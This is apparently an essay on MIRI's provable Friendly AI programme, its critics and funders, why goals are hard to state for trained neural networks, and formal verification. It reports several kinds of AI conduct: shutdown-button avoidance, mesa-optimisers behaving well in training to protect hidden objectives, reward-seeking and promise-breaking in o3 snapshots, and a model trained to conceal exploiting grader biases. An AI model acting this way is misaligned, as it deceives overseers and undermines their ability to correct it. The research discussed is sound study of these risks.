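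Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognise human happiness and try to increase it. Yudkowsky rejected such proposals with his example of an AI that makes tiny smiling faces. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard replied that this imagined superintelligence was worse than an ordinary person at telling people from drawings. He granted that SIAI's newer theory, in which the AI works out what humanity would want, no longer relied on the undefined words in the earlier one, but he doubted that the AI's predictions would converge on one answer.

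The 2005 critique also attacked the plan to prove an invariant. Any such proof would have to be in a formal system, and by Gödel's theorem such a system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable. Hibbard also cited an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose as showing that a machine based on a consistent system must be less capable than a human.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because a particular program's invariant need not be one of the unprovable statements, and designers can choose a program they can prove things about. Few logicians accept Penrose's argument. Still, Hibbard was right that the institute had published no details of its planned proof. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published some in 2013, their main difficulty came from a theorem closely related to Gödel's.

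By 2014 Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his affiliations, but he was still not persuaded that AI designers should rely on proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he observed that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic and towards statistical learning, and he called logical certainty "an illusion" for an agent that acts in the world. To prove that opening a gate will keep a valley dry, an agent has to assign probabilities to different environments and assume that its own memory is reliable. If those assumptions are guesses, the conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Hibbard suggested that designers should instead estimate the probability that an AI will depart from their intentions, and look for ways to reduce that probability.

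Hibbard also thought the Löbian obstacle was avoidable. By one physical estimate, the universe can have at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ states over the next trillion years. A theory about finitely many things is always consistent, and a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it, so an agent could do without the infinite arithmetic on which Löb's theorem depends. He conceded that a real agent might lack the memory to run the procedure. This is a large concession because the parent in the tiling problem needs a successor whose choices it cannot check one by one.

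### Could a team that insisted on proof finish first?

In 2005 Hibbard found it hard to imagine the institute building advanced AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the researchers with prison. He said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

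Goertzel's 2010 essay on the institute's "scary idea" also disputed the case for waiting. He argued that a mind picked at random might well be dangerous, but that nobody builds an AI that way, and people who built and taught one could hope to pass on some of their values. He was working on a general AI himself, and expected to learn more about AI ethics from experiments with early systems than from theory alone.

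Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique in 2012 that made a different argument about timing. He suggested that advanced AI might first arrive as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a plan and displays it for a person to accept or ignore. The following year he explained that he thought the odds of solving Friendly AI without such a tool were "basically zero", and that it therefore made sense to wait for the tool.

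Yudkowsky answered that people could not safely follow plans they did not understand. Suppose someone asks the tool to design a protein facility for curing malaria. The design might include a small, self-improving AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", because that also helps to cure malaria. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, thought people would catch this by asking the tool to predict what would happen with and without the component. This check works only if the tool's predictions are honest and readable, and the two men disagreed about how hard that would be to achieve. Nate Soares later conceded that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and cited Karnofsky's critique.

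On LessWrong in January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala made the most direct case against relying on proof alone. They accepted that the institute was ahead in the theory of friendliness, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to be ahead in building an AI. Other groups were already building large, messy systems by whatever methods worked. They added that the proof might contain a mistake. They compared a perfectly safe theory that had a 10% chance of success with cruder measures that had a 40% chance of success and, if they succeeded, a 40% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 10% for the theory and 16% for the cruder measures. They wanted people to work on both.

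Yudkowsky replied that anyone content with a 40% chance of success would never examine the problem closely enough to learn that the true chance was close to zero, because small risks accumulate over a billion rewrites. He advised isolating one part of the problem and finding a solution to it that one could know was correct.

The reply is good if an AI starts to rewrite itself rapidly soon after it is built. Fox and Sotala had already accepted that crude measures might be useless in that case. But they thought it might not happen, and that imperfect measures might keep imperfect systems under control for years. If an immediate explosion has probability *q* and makes crude measures worthless, then on Fox and Sotala's numbers those measures give a safe outcome with probability 0.16 × (1 − *q*). This is below the theory's 0.10 when *q* exceeds 37.5%. The 10% and 40% figures were only illustrations,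 but the disagreement was more about the likelihood of an immediate explosion than about the value of proof.

In a reply, the institute's side conceded that its design would probably not have a lead in the race. It still hoped to try, and to influence whoever got there first.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky held a meeting with Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who spoke for MIRI. Karnofsky had often agreed with Amodei and Steinhardt that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he told the meeting that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript and a summary of the disagreements, which it released once all five participants were happy with the wording.

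Muehlhauser said early on that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So MIRI was not predicting that the first general AI would run on logic. It wanted a safe AI to have a different architecture from the start, just as engineers design autopilot software differently from ordinary programs.

Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical Google vision system in a Friendly AI. The system would be about as good as the human visual cortex, but it would use statistical learning, so nobody could say exactly what was going on inside. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the system was used to form beliefs, not to choose actions. Elsewhere in the conversation he sorted other components in the same way.

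| Component | Yudkowsky's view in 2013 |
|---|---|
| A program that suggests proofs to a trusted checker | Acceptable, unless it is a hostile superintelligence that could break out |
| Vision learned by a well-understood statistical method | Acceptable |
| Learned rules for acting in the outside world | Basically fine with the algorithms and computers of the time, though he was a little nervous about the effects |
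| A mass of evolved programs that nobody understands | Much more worrying |
| Learned rules for how the AI rewrites itself | Frightening, and perhaps usable after another 50 years of research |

He drew the line at self-modification because a mistake there could "twist the future purpose of the system". Beliefs and goals were treated differently because, in Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against altered goals. If an AI believes that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and either the healthy parts of the system correct the belief or the AI stops working. But if a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths give no sign that anything is wrong.

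Yudkowsky also thought the order of construction mattered. Someone who began with a Friendly architecture could use learned parts in many places. He was much more pessimistic about starting with a finished AI made of such parts and trying to add friendliness, though he thought it might be possible to reuse individual pieces. He ruled out systems in which learning produced everything, including the part that decides what the system will become, but not machine learning in general.

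Steinhardt asked why statistical guarantees could not replace proof. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted such guarantees, but only under their stated conditions. If someone draws 1,000 items at random from a barrel and all are good, a standard rule puts the chance that the next is bad at 1 in 1,002, given no other information. But the rule applies only if the next item comes from the same barrel. A superintelligent AI would have abilities that no earlier version had, so testing the earlier versions would be like drawing from a different barrel. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could establish even a 90% chance that such an AI would behave well.

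Yudkowsky's example was again about smiles. An AI wants people to smile, and at first it can only get smiles by making people happy. It passes 10,000 tests. Later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly, and it fills the world with them. Steinhardt and Amodei answered, much as Hibbard had in 2005, that this was a strangely brittle AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between a smile and happiness all along, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew how it had behaved but didn't know its goal.

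That reply answers the charge of brittleness, since two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every test. Steinhardt had a better objection. He argued that circumstances change all the time and that an AI that failed whenever they changed would never reach superintelligence, so its makers would already have dealt with smaller versions of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems were similar at a deep level and said this was the only reason for hope, but he expected many things to change at once when an AI surpassed people. None of the participants had evidence about whether a system that copes with ordinary changes would cope with that one.

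Even if the doubts about testing are justified, a proof may not be available, and Yudkowsky was vague about what he would prove. He said that logic is a bad fit for the uncertain outside world, and that the theorems would be about the AI's reasoning. He first suggested proving that the AI updates its beliefs by the laws of probability, but pointed out that exact updating takes too much computation. He then suggested proving that it approximates those laws without extra loss each time it rewrites itself, but said that this was probably impossible too. He ended by hoping to prove that the AI could expect its reasoning to improve, with no separate chance of error at each rewrite. Yudkowsky still had only a rough idea of what the central theorem would state in the same month that Muehlhauser disowned the phrase "provably Friendly".

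Both sides thought much depended on whether people could see what an AI was doing inside. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He was not optimistic, because he thought AI researchers first look for methods that work and only then try to interpret them. But he misjudged which methods would matter, saying that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were less mysterious than the old ones, and that researchers now liked methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals.

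The meeting also cleared up a misunderstanding about the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky had often said that it was not a big obstacle to AI, and Steinhardt had taken this to mean that it was a small one. Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all, since it might not arise in a future theory of AI. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and very few problems in Friendly AI were. His explanation weakens the objection that MIRI had mistaken a puzzle about logic for the main danger. It also weakens the case for the theorems, because a problem chosen partly for being precise may have little to do with the systems people eventually build.

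They had a similar difficulty with the shutdown button. Steinhardt first proposed a machine that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand steps and stops when it reads a 1, and he thought researchers in program verification had probably solved problems like this already. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine the AI runs on. An AI that wanted to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks would have reason to build itself a new machine without the property, or to put a hand between a person and the button. Steinhardt came to see this harder problem, but thought several others it depended on should come first. He also objected to starting from a "rational agent", which he thought assumed a good deal about what AI would be like, and he considered the standard theory of rational choice a bad framework for AI.

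The two sides disagreed about how much of the work lay in giving the AI the right goal. Yudkowsky expected about 10% of the work to go into finding the rule by which an AI should learn its values, and 90% into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working as it improved itself. Steinhardt was much more excited about the 10%. He thought an AI that predicted people well would form a concept of what they really want, among perhaps a thousand concepts it used to explain their behaviour. The difficulty, in his view, would be connecting this concept to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would form the concept at all. He argued that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and an AI needs to know this to predict them, but it has no reason to work out what they would want without this quirk unless its goals already depend on the answer.

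### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Karnofsky went on to lead the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, which reviewed MIRI's research far more systematically in 2016. It asked for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially good, preferably by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty. The fifth was a program by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that lets HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs, reason about its own proofs. All five concerned the reliability of an AI's reasoning. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* lists two other kinds of alignment research, capturing human values and limiting the damage when a system is imperfect, and the review did not sample MIRI's work on either.

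Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Steinhardt, Amodei, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano. They were well informed, but two of them had argued against Yudkowsky in 2013 and Christiano had written papers with MIRI. Two advisers reviewed each of the four papers MIRI had written. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

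The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and reviewed it, but no outside expert did. The outside reviews therefore did not cover the result that MIRI thought more impressive than its older work.

Before the reviews began, Soares forecast how the outside reviewers would rate each paper. He published the forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

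| Paper | Forecast: bad / "meh" / good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | New, difficult and exceptionally well written |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One liked the general area but not the particular problems; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
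| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016), the outside expert who reviewed the HOL paper called its result an important milestone, though the program had not yet been tried on any software that updates itself. The expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But both advisers who read the paper doubted that the problem it addressed would matter. One thought people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and would instead train systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable they were. The other expected AI to use logic where it helped, without basing all its reasoning on proofs.

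Open Philanthropy described the work overall as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but made an exception for the HOL paper. It compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of its view that the agenda had little potential in general, and some advisers thought a well-executed version could be valuable.

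Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy wanted to allow for error in its own assessment, to keep unusual approaches going in a small field, and to recognise that MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early; it was not endorsing the theorems. Part of the grant also compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

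### What the reviewers could judge

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that strong proofs about real systems were unlikely by default. He saw two real disagreements with the advisers. He thought it much harder than they did to make a very capable AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and easier to change which kind of AI came first through basic research. He also argued that rules of thumb would not avoid the problem of self-reference, because an approximation to a method that fails will probably fail too.

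Some of the reviewers' objections had clear answers. One reviewer asked why the paper on delayed feedback had not used a standard forecasting method, and Soares pointed to an example in the paper where that method fails. Another objection was to a step in the main proof, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI posted a clarification. Reviewers are well placed to find errors, missing references and easier solutions, and to estimate how many other people could have done the work.

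Reviewers are less well placed to say where a line of theory will lead. Soares thought that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delayed feedback was compelling on its own. The first gives a way to respect logical relations between mathematical statements, and the second gives a way to learn from patterns in them, but the simplest methods for the two turned out to be incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could not have known this. But logical induction did not answer the advisers' main doubt, which was whether such theory would apply to the AI that people were going to build.

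MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky wrote beforehand that the ideas that ended up in a safe AI would have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think anyone could have found, and that difficult proofs were a sign of confusion. If this is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI had made real progress, and expects lukewarm reviews with a probability of 80% if it had and 90% if it had not. Lukewarm reviews should then lower their estimate from 50% to 47%. If reviewers were better at recognising progress, so that the probability of lukewarm reviews despite real progress was 30% instead of 80%, the estimate should fall to 25%.

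But a research programme cannot rely on this defence for long, because it could use the same defence whether it was succeeding or failing. Amodei made a similar complaint in 2013, when Yudkowsky said that other people who proposed ideas about Friendly AI never seemed to attack their own proposals. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, where the right way to think was itself in dispute. Soares answered in 2016 that MIRI's mathematical intuitions should become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

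Dewey published a longer assessment in 2017, which he did not regard as the final word. He saw the appeal of basic science because nobody could satisfactorily explain how an AI should reason and make decisions. It might give engineers a language for stating what a system will do in different circumstances, or help them design better tests. But he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down more detailed arguments for MIRI's version of this research, and felt that they had not captured MIRI's views very well. Soares had already admitted, in an online exchange after the 2016 review, that he had not spent enough time understanding Dewey's position. Both sides took the same danger seriously, but after four years of discussion the funder still could not state MIRI's case in a form that both recognised. MIRI may have explained a good idea badly, or the idea may never have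 been clear enough to explain.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its funding. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the renewed grant was $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the 2016 figure and not far below the $1.5 million it had decided against that year.

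## Why the theorem was hard to state for trained neural networks

Open Philanthropy's advisers expected MIRI's theory to help least if deep learning produced the first very capable AI. A trained network is an exact mathematical object, and anyone with a copy can prove things about it, such as that a given input leads to a given output. But a theorem that an AI "will always try to be Friendly" has to specify which part of the AI is its goal, which part is its model of the world, and how the AI uses them to choose an action. Someone who writes an agent by hand can name these parts in a specification because they put them there, but training a network doesn't give the developer a list of them.

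### Looking for the parts

A hand-written program for the delivery robot that compares a fast road with a slow one contains a score for each result, the chance of each result on each road, and an instruction to take the road with the higher average score. A theorem can refer to all of these. If the makers instead train a network to turn camera images into steering commands, the scores are in the training program, which stays at the factory, and the robot need not contain them.

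In a language model, the counterpart of the decision rule is the rule for picking the next word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the surrounding program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. People wrote this rule and can read it, but it is the same whether the model is writing a poem or planning a burglary, so a theorem about it would not show what the model is trying to do. If the model weighs options, it does so earlier, in arithmetic that nobody has labelled.

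Networks can also form something like a world model. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes simulated agents that had to explore, find food and survive. The agents had no built-in planner, but they learned to remember patches of food and to plan ahead in a rudimentary way. The researchers could detect these abilities only after training, with methods borrowed from neuroscience. A specification cannot refer to a world model that nobody has located, and a second training run might store the same knowledge differently.

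Self-modification raises the same difficulty. In the dam example, the parent agent first read its successor's program and verified that the successor acts only on proofs, and the Löbian obstacle arose after that. An AI that built its successor the way AI companies now build their models could not do this verification, because it could understand every line of the training program and still not know what the finished network would pursue.

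### What training rewards and what a network pursues

A theorem that took the training score as the system's goal would describe the training, but the finished network might pursue a different goal. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a system's actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the obvious candidate for the goal, and the designers could put it in a theorem because they wrote or chose the grader.

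Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches for possibilities that do well by an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible networks for one with a low loss. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, with an objective of its own. They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

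"Risks from Learned Optimization" called a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Its objective only has to produce good scores during training, so it could match the designers' objective everywhere or only on the training examples. In the case the paper presented as most worrying, the network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its real objective. A network might also contain no internal search, only many rules of thumb, and then it would have no objective for a theorem to specify. The paper relied on argument and reported no experiment showing a network of the worrying kind.

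Experiments soon showed the milder failure. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

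*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows a similar confusion while training is still under way. The agent's task is to reach a piece of cheese by the shortest path. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent went through three phases:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
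2. It headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese, wherever that was.

The reward stayed the same throughout, but the agent appeared to pursue first a corner and then a piece of cheese. Each phase brought its behaviour closer to optimal and made the network more complex by the researchers' measure. Stopping training in the second phase would have produced an agent that sought the corner, even though its reward depended only on the cheese.

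This is partly good news, because training on varied positions eventually produced the intended behaviour. The setting was also small enough for the researchers to draw an arrow on every square showing where the agent would go, but nobody can draw such a chart for a language model.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

More varied training can distinguish the goal of reaching a corner from the goal of reaching a piece of cheese. It is less able to distinguish "do what the designers intend" from "do what the grader rewards", because a good grader rewards what the designers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second goal reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, stray text reveals a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

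Telling a model what the grader wants and watching what it does is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the documents had to set two parties against each other because, in early trials, a model that learned what one party liked would conclude that the other parties liked it too.

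Researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one story, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If each copy adopts the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

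| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. So the late snapshot was honest mostly when it had learned that the grader, rather than the leadership, favored honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

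Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It nearly always identified the right party, but did badly on three of four tests with a model trained to please users. The trend in o3 was also uneven, with a smaller rise and mixed evidence on two of the four main coding tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not see the effect. This was one person's course project and doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seekers, or not at every scale.

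Even a perfect version of this measurement would not supply the goal that a theorem needs, because it shows only how behaviour on certain tasks changes with certain beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that a model that wants approval for its own sake would get the same result as one that wants approval so that nobody will modify it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and they carry different risks.

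A model's aims may also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many were broken or impossible, so cheating was often the way to score. The resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on tests, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers added a note that it would receive a grade and made a grader clearly visible. A single utility function could describe such a model if it took the situation as an input, but a theorem about the model would then have to cover how it determines whether it is being graded.

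### Why reading the reward function is not enough

Two lines of work from late 2026 try to predict which tendencies training will strengthen. They borrow from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it goes along with something useful. In the simplest case, where training increases the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its reward,

change in the trait's frequency = (covariance of reward and trait) / (average reward).

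Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in 40% of its answers, and that these answers receive an average reward of 0.8 while the others receive 0.5. The average reward overall is 0.62, and the covariance between reward and the presence of such reasoning is 0.072. One round of training therefore raises the frequency of such reasoning by about 0.072/0.62, or 12 percentage points, to 52%, even though the grader scored only the answers and never checked for the reasoning.

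*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea first on a very simple model with 512 questions and 16 possible answers each. The reward depends on a hidden quality of the answers, and the experimenters add a trait that is correlated with this quality but absent from the reward function. With the reward function unchanged, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A designer therefore could not predict which traits would spread from the reward function alone, because that depends on which traits happen to accompany success in the model being trained.

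In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a general framework for measuring these pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* and tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show how this could happen. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only there, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward is reinforced on all of them. With enough variety, the habit becomes dominant even if it starts out very rare.

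The toy model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. One reader objected that working out what the grader rewards may be worthless until the model has the specific skill to provide it, and then it is only extra work. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and is harmless. Both objections are reasonable, and the essay itself says not to take the details too seriously. If the framework holds up, it could support statements useful to engineers, such as "this training setup makes reward-seeking more common". But such a statement is a statistical forecast about a population of behaviours, while a friendliness proof would have to hold for every action of one particular system.

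### Finding a goal inside the network

Researchers have also looked for goals in the networks' internal activity. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates whether some fact, such as "someone is grading this", is represented in the activity of the network's units. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish tasks that were easy to cheat on from other tasks, and the distinction became clearer during training. When researchers pushed the internal activity away from the pattern representing the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

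That last result is the strongest, because a probe alone might pick up information that the network contains but never uses. When the researchers changed the representation, the network's behaviour changed too, so they had found something in the network that people can name and that influences what it does.

In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that score chatbots and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three worked out the hidden aim. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its internal numbers or training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of such a model for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

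These methods may catch many bad aims before a model does harm, but finding one influence on a model's choices does not rule out others. A proof that a robot always tries to deliver parcels safely would have to account for everything that influences its choices.

### Was deep learning to blame?

Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks in two posts of late 2008, before they came to dominate the field. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reproduces a summary of the first, dated 17 November, which treats logic-based AI and neural networks as two designs among many. Yudkowsky mocked people who still presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea after three decades without real AI, though he added that those decades did not justify any particular conclusion. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias, where the post appeared, discussed his point that mathematical progress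 is slow, as in the 17 years between early networks and the method that later trained them. He thought this was a reason to start on the theory of friendliness decades before anyone needed it.

The second post, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, came out on 7 December and attacked the hope of building a mind without understanding it. A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* replied that people can build things they don't understand, and routinely do so in machine learning. The reader was right that this is possible, but the success of neural networks has not shown whether it is safe.

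In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what a more legible AI was supposed to look like, and whether its programmers would have typed in facts such as "tires are usually black". The Cyc project had been trying to write down common sense by hand since 1984 and never came close to general intelligence. If nobody types in the facts, the source code has to contain an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be short and easy to read, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model that was nevertheless opaque.

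Others had already argued that opacity is not specific to neural networks. In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a small diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" lead to "wet pavement" seems clear mainly because a person wrote those words on it. The calculation does not use the labels. A model of the same type with a million variables learned from data would have no labels, and its readers would have to work out what each variable meant, as they do with a network. In 2023 the writer 1a3orn suggested that giant matrices might even be the best case, since a network repeats a few simple operations and other ways of building a mind might be much messier. Cole Wyeth argued in 2025 that even a learner designed to be transparent will be under pressure to become opaque.

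The most rigorous argument of this kind is much older. In 2006 Shane Legg proved that powerful predictors must be complex. A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence to defeat it:

1. Write a program that runs the predictor on the digits so far and outputs the opposite of its guess.
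2. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong.
3. The new program is only slightly longer than the predictor, say by *c* bits.
4. So a predictor that learns every sequence some program of *n* bits can generate must itself be longer than about *n* − *c* bits.

Legg also proved that predictors above a certain level of power exist, but that a given formal theory cannot prove that any specific predictor is that powerful. This looks ominous for a programme that relied on proofs about very intelligent programs.

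But Legg's theorem concerns predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences built to defeat them. It doesn't determine how well a short program can do in the actual world, and GPT-3's short training program did very well once it had enough text to learn from. A complex program can also still be readable, just as people can look things up in an encyclopedia even though it is long and hard to compress. And because the theorem is about prediction, it implies nothing about whether a predictor's owner can attach a short, readable goal to it.

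Several people who answered Byrnes thought he had asked for too much legibility. On their reading, Yudkowsky never expected people to understand every fact an AI had learned. He wanted them to understand the format in which it stored its beliefs, the rules it used to update those beliefs and choose actions, and its goal. A superintelligence would know many things its makers could not follow, but its goal could still be simple. This reading fits what Yudkowsky said in 2013, when he was basically happy to include a learned vision system that helped an AI form beliefs. It also explains how GPT-3 differs from the design he had in mind. People could read GPT-3's training rule, but a single process shaped the network's knowledge, preferences and way of choosing, without a boundary between them. In Yudkowsky's design, learning would fill in the beliefs, while the goal and the decision rule would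 remain separate pieces of code.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and shogi in 2017, is one small version of this design. It uses a trained network to judge positions and suggest moves, but people wrote the search procedure and the rules that define a win. A system can therefore use learning and still have a goal that people can read in its code.

One commenter argued, much as Yudkowsky had with computer chips, that people who want to prove a program safe should restrict how they build it. Even tiny programs can be hard to prove things about. One example takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but by 2025 mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove that all numbers do, without success. Ordinary training has no rule that keeps computations like this out of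 a network, though a different way of building AI might have had one.

It was too optimistic to say that only the goal and the rules had to be readable, because a goal has to refer to something. In chess, the rules of the game define a win, so the goal doesn't depend on anything the AI has learned. A goal about old ladies or diamonds depends on the AI's beliefs about the world, and if those are opaque, even a short, readable goal may have nothing to refer to. A reward channel avoids this problem but gives the AI a reason to tamper with the channel. Some people hoped that a well-designed store of beliefs would connect its levels, so that one could start from the chemistry of rubber and find the tire. Others hope to find a part of a trained network that works like a goal and replace it with one that people wrote. Both ideas require a world model that is at least partly legible.

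Deep learning therefore explains part of the difficulty. Any AI that learned enough to be very capable would probably have had a world model that people found hard to read, and MIRI had listed the problem of pointing to things in such a model before language models mattered. Training the whole system at once also hid the goal and the decision rule, which a different design might have left visible. Nobody has shown that such a design could match today's networks outside games and similar narrow settings. If the robot's makers found that it delivered more parcels when training could adjust the decision rule too, they would have a commercial reason to allow that. The list of scores in the program would then no longer determine which road the robot took.

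## What has been formally verified in software and in neural networks

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program or network meets its specification. Engineers have done this for a complete operating-system kernel and, with much narrower specifications, for neural networks of up to 138 million parameters, but nobody has done it for an AI's goals.

### The seL4 kernel

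A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, so nothing protects other programs from its bugs. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, kept its seL4 kernel small so that they could verify it. The group counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools.

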